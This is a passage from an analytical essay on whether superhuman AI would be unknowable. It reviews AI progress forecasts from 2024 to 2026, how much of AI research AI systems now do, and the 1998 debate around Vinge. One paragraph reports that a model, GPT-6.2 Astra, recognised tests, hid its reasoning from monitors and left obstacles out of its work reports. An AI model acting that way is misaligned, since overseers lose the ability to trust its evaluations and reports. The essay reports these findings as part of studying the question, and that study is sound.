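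The trend broke in 2024, when people still did nearly all AI research. In 2026, when AI did much more of it, the index rose about as fast as Epoch's published rate implied. The index therefore does not yet show that AI-led research makes the pace of progress harder to predict.

It is much harder to predict which company will be ahead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with Astra, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind.

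By the middle of November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index. If the best score had kept rising by 15 points a year since GPT-5, it would have reached 170 by early December. Actual scores are hard to compare with that figure because Epoch changed its statistical method on 4 November. An undated dashboard by Globaia puts the best score at 174, but it gives the original GPT-4 122 points, compared with 126 in Epoch's earlier table, so the two may not use the same scale.

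### Sudden jumps on single tests

Scores on a single test can change much faster. ARC-AGI-3 puts AI systems in unfamiliar games without telling them the rules, and people can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent on 24 July. A straight line through those two results reaches about 40 per cent by 3 September, but *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported the foundation's score for Astra as 62.7 per cent.

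OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9 per cent. Astra got that score with software features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory, so 62.7 per cent is the fairer figure to compare with earlier models.

Epoch's curve shows how steady progress can produce a jump like this. If a is 0.5, a model 10 points below the test's difficulty gets 0.7 per cent of it right, and a model one point above gets 62 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5 per cent, has 155 points on the index, 11 fewer than Astra. The scores could therefore have jumped without a sudden change in the models' general ability.

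But a forecaster would have needed to know the test's difficulty in advance, which is very hard to estimate while every model is failing. A model 10 points below the difficulty gets 0.7 per cent of questions right, and a model 20 points below gets less than 0.01 per cent, but these look much the same on a test with a hundred questions. If models improve by 15 points a year, the next ones might pass 50 per cent in eight months or in sixteen. We can predict that scores on a new test will probably rise sharply at some point, but not when.

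We also can't tell from a model's score on the index what work it can do. Epoch's staff gave six AI models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. Three weeks later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the newer models did not meet the standard for an employee either. Earlier, in February, AI had failed every task that Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, took from his own job. He forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

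Surprises also come from abilities that the tests don't measure. In early December, US agencies and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in code-breaking. In *AI #197*, thezvi took this as a reminder that AI will gain abilities nobody had considered in advance, some of which will seem obvious afterwards. The details were still unclear, but even with a perfect forecast of the index, banks would not have known to check their encryption.

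### Forecasters who were too slow or too fast

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils. The median expert gave an 8.6 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and the median superforecaster gave 2.3 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores.

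The squared error of these forecasts is 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 per cent. One bad result does not prove much, since a forecaster who gives a 2.3 per cent chance to each of fifty events should expect about one to happen. But both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI tests. The institute suggested in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

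Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues overestimated how fast AI would progress in 2025. In April of that year they published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. They expected the best AI systems to solve 85 per cent of the problems on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best published scores that summer were about 75 per cent. When they graded their 2025 predictions, they found that progress on the measures they had quantified was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, although most of their less precise predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the scenario's 32 months would become 49, and superintelligence would arrive in the spring of 2029.

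These forecasts were all about research led by people, so they belong to the baseline. They show that baseline accuracy is not very high. Evidence for the mild claim would have to show forecasters doing worse than this as AI took over more of the work.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its AI system, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and research in May 2026. In September the company published estimates of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact figures may be unreliable. It also found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

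This is less surprising than it may seem. If AI does a share f of the work in no time at all, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

With f at 0.26, research would go 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half of the work instantly to double the pace. Writing code is only part of AI research. If it used to take a quarter of researchers' time, and AI now did 80 per cent of it, f would be only 0.2. The share of work that Claude leads only approximates f, because people spend time supervising that work and get help from Claude with the work they lead themselves. Many experiments also have to wait for computers, however quickly somebody designs them.

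OpenAI describes its progress in terms of jobs. On the day Astra was released, Latent Space reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, considered Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. OpenAI uses "automated research intern" to mean a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to research, and the system needed some human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

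In November, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement (quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, a model reaches this level if using it helps as much as giving each researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The next level, "Critical", covers AI that can do all of the research itself, and OpenAI has not said that any model has reached it.

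The figures so far cover AI that helps human researchers or leads some projects under their supervision, while the mild claim is about what happens after superhuman minds take over. A trend that held through the first stage could still break at the second, as the early 2024 trend did when reasoning models arrived.

The data could also become less reliable. According to the same statement by OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when someone was testing it. In some tests it was better at hiding its reasoning from its monitoring systems, and it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Forecasters can't rely on test results unless they know that models would behave the same way outside the tests.

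OpenAI has suggested another way to track progress, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, which is to measure the perplexity of models at an early stage of training, when they are learning to predict the next word in a text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as if it had to guess between four equally likely words, so a lower number is better. Companies can predict such measures very well. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final training loss, a closely related measure, using models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) also warned that some abilities remained hard to predict. A model's perplexity does not show whether it will be able to design a drug or break a code.

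### Vinge's signs and dates

In his replies to the 1998 debate, Vinge listed signs that would show whether the singularity was coming. The first was how engineers built software. He would bet against the singularity if they kept using deterministic methods, but thought it was probably on its way if they turned to non-deterministic, "biological" methods for very powerful computers. He thought that in ten or fifteen years, the most powerful systems might best be described in terms of animals, or at least of biology.

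This was a good forecast, though perhaps a few years early. Engineers train today's leading AI systems as large neural networks, a method loosely inspired by the brain, instead of writing the rules the systems follow. They then study the trained networks to find out how they work. One such study, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, is titled *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants, which is the kind of complaint people used to make about animals rather than software.

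Vinge contrasted this sign with a scenario in which AI never reaches the human level. In this scenario, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the best possible software improves only in proportion to the logarithm of hardware power. Epoch's index looks rather like this. According to Globaia's dashboard, the computing power used for AI grows fivefold each year, while the index rises by about 15 points. If we attribute all the progress to hardware, each fivefold increase in computing power adds the same number of points, which is a logarithmic relationship.

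But some of the progress came from better methods, and each point on the index does not add the same amount of usefulness. On a steep enough test, a gain of 11 points takes a system from almost complete failure to a score of 62 per cent. Vinge admitted that his rule gave no way to measure how effective software is. The two scenarios may also be easier to combine than he expected, because engineers adopted the biological methods and still needed enormous increases in hardware.

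His second sign was that the most effective research organisations would not suffer crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. This sign has not clearly appeared. AI companies can now run thousands of agents on one mathematical problem, but they still compete hard for people. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* includes a June 2026 report that OpenAI and Anthropic were "loading up on talent", and that an entry-level economist at Anthropic earned nearly three times a typical American professor's salary. Companies don't usually pay this much for people they could easily do without. But these companies can afford such salaries, so the shortage may be worse at universities than at the companies Vinge's sign is about.

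The third was lasting technological unemployment, rather than jobs moving between parts of the economy. In 1993 Vinge expected truly productive work to be done by an ever smaller elite. The evidence for lasting unemployment is still weak. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they titled their update *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*. Some of these young people may find work in other fields, as weavers' children did. It will take years to tell whether the unemployment lasts. Epoch's results suggest that AI cannot yet replace many of the workers it helps.

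Vinge also said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, which was a nontrivial forecast because AI enthusiasts had been promising human-level machines for decades. As of December 2026, four years remained until the end of 2030.

Latent Space reported in September that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said artificial general intelligence had arrived. In November his colleague Noam Brown said GPT-6.2 Astra surpassed top human intelligence in some domains. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, is more cautious in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines general intelligence as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and says Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" qualifies. A superhuman mind would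 have to meet a much higher standard.

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave 2050 as its median date for AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that such AI arrives this century. The panel's date may be too late, as the 2022 forecasts about the Olympiad were, but it would have to be about twenty years too late for Vinge to be right about 2030.

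## Did the claim stop people from inquiring?

In his 1998 comment, Hanson called the word "unknowable" a "mental block" that kept a great many intelligent people from thinking seriously about what would happen after superhuman minds arrived. Bostrom used the same phrase when he complained that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity.

A claim can stop people from inquiring by giving them a good reason to stop, or by discouraging them without one. For example, people will stop going to a library if it has burned down, but also if they hear a false rumour that it has. Vinge's critics made both complaints about his claim.

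### Would there be any point in inquiring?

Bostrom argued that if we could know nothing about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because we could not tell how our actions now would affect that world.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to make companies test a powerful AI system for a year before they release it. The expected benefit of the rule is

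(p₁ − p₂) × V

where p₁ is the chance of a good outcome with the rule, p₂ is the chance without it, and V is how much better the good outcome would be than the bad one. If nobody could know anything about the later world, nobody would have grounds for giving p₁ and p₂ different values. The benefit would then be zero however large V was, so the rule would not be worth even a small cost.

The mild claim doesn't have this consequence. Superhuman progress could be qualitatively less understandable than past progress while people still had some idea which precautions would help. If the rule raised humanity's chance of survival from 50 to 52 per cent, it would save an expected 160 million of the roughly eight billion people alive today, so even a forecast only slightly better than a guess would be useful to the government.

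Even under the strong claim, people could have a reason to delay the singularity. They know a fair amount about life without superhuman minds, and most people would rather keep what they know than trade it for something they know nothing about, though a gambler might choose differently. But nobody could have a reason to prefer one way of building a superhuman mind to another, which is the choice Bostrom was worried about.

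The strong claim also leaves people free to ask whether it is true. In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether any given equation of a certain type has whole-number solutions. Mathematicians worked on the question until 1970, when Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists. Nobody has a comparable proof that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

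Nielsen described a more sweeping reason for giving up. His "Defeatist Hypothesis" holds that new technology will make possible anything the laws of physics allow, so trying to make predictions is pointless. He thought Vinge's idea of the singularity needed this hypothesis and two others, that AIs would soon dominate every area of life in which human superiority had mattered and that we could not predict anything after that. Nielsen doubted all three. He thought very intelligent beings might not want to dominate everyone else, and gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president.

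The conclusion of the Defeatist Hypothesis does not follow from its premise. For example, physics allows a town to paint all its houses purple, and the paint is cheap, but we can predict that few towns will. Nielsen added that there would be plenty left to study even if the premise were true, because people do not yet understand very well what the laws of physics allow or how to achieve it.

Vinge probably did not think inquiry was futile. In his replies, he wrote that people can learn which symptoms to watch for and which strategies are safest by playing with plausible scenarios.

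The mild claim does give people a reason to inquire differently. They might proceed more slowly and watch for early signs of change, because they can't count on predicting what comes next. It may also lead some people to work on something else. If answering a question about the later world took ten times as much work as answering one about malaria, a researcher could reasonably choose malaria.

### Hanson's request to Vinge

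Hanson quoted Sandberg to show that the claim discouraged inquiry in practice. Sandberg had written that many discussions end with the statement that we cannot predict anything about the world after the singularity. He compared this to religious believers ending an inquiry by saying that something is "the Will of God".

Sandberg was criticising one of his three meanings of "singularity", the transcension, in which people become something more than human. He considered it the most dangerous because it is the most overwhelming, and he worried that people would see it as destiny and feel helpless. This is partly a complaint about inevitability, which is different from unknowability, since people can feel helpless about something they understand well, such as getting old.

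Vinge noticed a similar danger in Yudkowsky's comment, which presented the singularity as both good and practically inevitable. Vinge wanted to agree, but pointed out that many successful ideologies had made both claims, whether or not they were true. Peter McCluskey, another commentator, blamed the word "singularity". He thought its mathematical associations encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect a sudden vertical jump, and so discouraged realistic thinking. He suggested "transcendence" instead. Vinge liked the suggestion, although he saw that "transcendence" had religious associations.

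Hanson also reported that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people for even considering an analysis of the later world, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Vinge did not do so, but he replied that speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition was gradual. In a message in the selection by Finney and colleagues, he said he usually speculated after acknowledging that he had no business doing so.

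It is odd that Vinge made the importance of speculating depend on a gradual transition, because people would most need to have done their thinking in advance if the transition were sudden. He may have thought that a sudden transition would leave nobody time to use what they had worked out, but people could use it beforehand, just as engineers strengthen buildings before an earthquake because there is no time to do it during one. In September 1998 Vinge rated a very sudden transition as the most likely future.

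Vinge's other replies suggest that he saw some use in this. He called a sudden transition during an arms race one of the few really deadly possibilities. He imagined two states, each convinced that the first to build a superhuman mind would win for good, spying on each other with better and better technology until, in the final hours, they took very big risks. If Vinge was right, governments have a good reason to avoid such a race, but they could not know this if the strong claim were literally true.

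### Yudkowsky's "Mu"

Yudkowsky came closest to the attitude that Hanson complained about. In his 1998 comment he asked whether the singularity would really happen, whether people could avoid it, and what life would be like afterwards. He answered "Yes", "No" and "Mu". In a Zen story, a monk asks whether a dog has Buddha-nature, and the master replies "Mu". Western writers often take this to mean that the question rests on a mistake and that the monk should withdraw it.

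Yudkowsky expected so little of our world to survive that he thought anyone arguing about the world after the singularity must be able to program the argument into a blank-slate AI, which would not share our assumptions. This demand is reasonable, since someone who asks what people will eat after the singularity, for example, has assumed that people will still exist and eat.

In the same comment, however, Yudkowsky asked whether the singularity was a good thing, and answered "Yes" rather than "Mu". He thought so because superhuman minds would be better than we are at working out what is good, more likely to be influenced by it and better able to bring it about. He admitted that he could not model the singularity, but if we can't sensibly ask what the later world will be like, we can't say that it will be good.

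Sullivan's comment contains an example of a rebuke. He was replying to a message on the Extropians list, apparently by Yudkowsky, that said "The Powers are beyond our ability to comprehend. Get the picture?" ("Powers" are the superhuman minds in *A Fire Upon the Deep*.) Sullivan answered that he did not, and explained why he thought people could understand such minds. The rebuke started an argument, though it might have silenced a less confident member of the list.

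### Too loose to analyse

Late in the debate, on 11 September, Hanson complained instead that many people expected a big, fast change, but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, so their discussions quickly broke up into lists of possibilities. This was why he had asked them to focus on Vinge's version.

Five days later, Hanson concluded he had been wrong to assume that Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold people's attention. Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhuman minds would come and how fast things would change afterwards, but Hanson now thought these were not part of the concept, and that Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them. He compared Vinge to Eric Drexler, who had written a great deal about nanotechnology but, as far as Hanson knew, had never publicly defended his private opinions about how soon it would arrive.

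If this is right, the discussion failed mainly because people were talking about different things, which would have happened even if nobody had used the word "unknowable".

Yudkowsky considered the singularity a real event that Vinge had noticed rather than invented, so he thought Hanson was wrong to treat it as a concept in Vinge's mind. He therefore offered to defend his own version, which included unknowability, and expected that any serious flaw in it would probably be a flaw in Vinge's too. This is a sensible way to test an idea when its author is busy, but people who discuss a real event still have to agree on which event they mean. For example, two geologists may disagree about when the next big earthquake will hit Tokyo only because they disagree about what counts as big.

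Mitchell Porter, another commentator, proposed a more systematic method. He wanted people to collect every scenario, list the questions on which the scenarios differed, and make a table with a cell for each possible set of answers. Ten yes-or-no questions would give 1,024 cells, many of which nobody would have considered. Vinge found this attractive, although he said planners sometimes do better with three or four scenarios.

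Porter later joked to the list that he had found out what would happen by writing down some possibilities and flipping a coin, which confirmed that a superintelligence would be fundamentally incomprehensible to human beings. The joke illustrates Hanson's complaint, because a list of possibilities is not a forecast unless somebody has a reason to think some are more likely than others.

### How later writers handled the claim

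In an article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky divided ideas about the singularity into three schools. He gave each school a core claim and a strong one. The strong claims have different implications for somebody trying to predict the year 2099:

| School | Strong claim | Predicting 2099 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology follows smooth curves | Extend the curves |
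| Event horizon | Only an equally intelligent mind could know what a superhuman mind would do | Impossible |
| Intelligence explosion | Each improvement in intelligence leads to more than one further improvement of similar size | Expect much faster progress than the curves suggest |

How long the process continues depends heavily on how many further improvements each improvement leads to. If each leads to 1.1 more on average, the hundredth round contains nearly 14,000 improvements. If each leads to only 0.9, the process produces about ten improvements in total and then stops. Yudkowsky expected the first kind of process to continue until it reached physical limits. This is a forecast about superhuman minds, so nobody can consistently accept both it and the strong event horizon claim.

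Yudkowsky named Vinge as the advocate of the event horizon school. Its core claim is that minds more intelligent than ours will make the future different in kind, and "weirder by far than most science fiction". This is close to Vinge's mild claim, and Yudkowsky thought that the core claims of the three singularity schools supported one another. People could therefore keep the mild claim, drop the strong one and go on studying the intelligence explosion.

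The philosopher David Chalmers did something similar. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) mentioned a loose sense of the word, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, and then set it aside. He used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, and argued for one in four steps:

1. There will be AI at the human level or above.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
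3. If there is, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be AI of this last kind.

Chalmers used "soon" to mean within decades, and he expected the first step to take no more than a few centuries. His argument assumes that no disaster, decision to stop, or other obstacle gets in the way. He thought the most likely obstacles were a lack of motivation or active efforts at prevention.

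Chalmers was allowing for roughly the gap that Vinge had in mind, since a mouse is not much better than a goldfish at understanding human affairs. He agreed that we do not know what the later world will be like, but he thought we could make tentative generalisations about which outcomes would be better and which of our actions would make them more likely. For example, if we value scientific progress, it makes sense to build AIs that value it too, because they will probably build successors that share this value. He also thought that AI based on human brains might be less risky than AI designed from scratch, because it would probably have values like ours.

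If the strong claim were true, nobody could have grounds for advice like Chalmers's. His advice may still be wrong, and he admitted that very advanced AI might be so foreign that describing it as having values would not be useful.

Others stopped using the word "singularity". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) began by explaining what they were not claiming, because people associated the word with ideas they did not want to defend. They also refused to tell detailed stories about the future, since extra details make a story less likely to be true. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom dropped the word because it had too many meanings and sounded too utopian. He then spent most of the book on what a superintelligence might do and how people might control it.

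Yudkowsky also moved far from "Mu". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical paper, he asked how much a mind would gain by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. He called this an open problem and, in one section, compared what we want to know with what we can probably figure out.

A more recent philosophical argument is that researchers would do better to drop the concept of a "singularity" and work on real problems without it. On this argument, the word is meaningless unless it is meant literally or as a metaphor for exponential progress. The literal meaning requires something to become infinite, which probably never happens in nature. The evidence does not establish exponential progress, because the same data fit an S-shaped curve that levels off.

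The point about the data is good, because growth on an S-shaped curve is almost exponential at first. In Sandberg's equation, when knowledge has reached 1 per cent of its limit, its percentage growth rate is still 99 per cent of what it was at the beginning.

But Vinge denied that anything had to become infinite, and his claim did not depend on exponential growth lasting forever. If superhuman minds arrived before the curve levelled off, people would still want to know how much they could understand about those minds. The same argument also allows that machines might become superhumanly intelligent without a singularity. Dropping the word "singularity" would therefore not settle whether superhuman minds are knowable.

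### Was anyone put off?

The evidence that Vinge's claim deterred anyone is anecdotal. Hanson wrote of "a great many" people and Sandberg of "many discussions", but neither gave names or numbers. Of the 34 people Hanson invited to comment, 21 did not, but we can't tell whether they thought the subject was unknowable or were just busy.

Chalmers found that academic philosophers and scientists had largely ignored the singularity, and suggested that its speculative flavour might be the reason. He noted that few people had appreciated Good's article when it came out in the 1960s. Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" in 1982, so his claim could not have started the neglect.

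People who thought the topic unimportant sometimes gave reasons other than Vinge's claim. Chalmers's article drew 26 commentaries, and in *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered two commentators who thought other subjects mattered more. The AI researcher Drew McDermott named environmental catastrophe and nuclear war, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett named our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that if there was even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands for the internet and millions for the environment.

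The drama of the idea also attracted people. Chalmers first saw the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997 and was fascinated by the thought that all of human history might converge on a single point. Yudkowsky wrote that reading Vinge's *True Names* had shown him how he would spend the rest of his life.

These examples are also anecdotal, and they come from people who went on to publish, so they leave out anyone the claim may have discouraged from inquiring.

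Hanson could also be right about a narrower effect, that people avoided asking what the later world would be like. By Chalmers's count, about twelve of the 26 commentaries were mainly about whether human-level AI or a singularity would happen, and only three were mainly about its character and consequences. But much of Chalmers's own article was about whether there would be a singularity, and the commentators were responding to him, so his choice of topics is a simpler explanation for these counts. Hanson later wrote a book about a society of brain emulations, though he chose a kind of mind that is easier to predict.

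### The claim in public argument, 2025–2026

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used Vinge's image of a horizon in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that "we are past the event horizon". But he still thought people could predict what would come next. He wrote that 2026 would probably bring AI systems that could work out new insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the real world.

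Kokotajlo and his colleagues took the difficulty more seriously in *AI 2027*. They called their task impossible, and compared predicting how superhuman AI would go to predicting a third world war, except that superhuman AI would be even less like anything in the past. They still thought it worth trying, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to work through how a war over Taiwan might go. Their view is very close to Vinge's mild claim, and it did not stop them from writing a month-by-month scenario.

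Some people use unpredictability to argue for caution. Yampolskiy concluded from it that completely safe AI is impossible. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that we can't predict how a superintelligence would defeat us but can predict that it would, as with a strong chess program. By predicting the most important fact about the outcome, they reject the strong claim.

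In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last at least until scientists broadly agreed that people could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported doing so. Requiring scientific agreement makes sense only if people can learn enough about superhuman minds to judge whether they are safe, which would be impossible if the strong claim were true.

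Others use uncertainty to dismiss forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because we have no record of similar events and no precise model to calculate from. They don't rely on Vinge's claim, since they expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did.

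Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is a good reason to distrust anyone who puts the risk at exactly 7 per cent, but it would not justify doing nothing, because that makes sense only if the risk is small, which is also an estimate. They recommend policies that would help in many futures, such as making society more resilient.

Ignorance alone does not support caution either. Most healthy people would refuse a pill with unknown effects, because they know that a random chemical is more likely to harm a healthy body than to improve it. Someone about to die might take it. To justify banning superhuman minds because they are unpredictable, we would need similar knowledge, for example that most of the goals such a mind might have would be bad for us.
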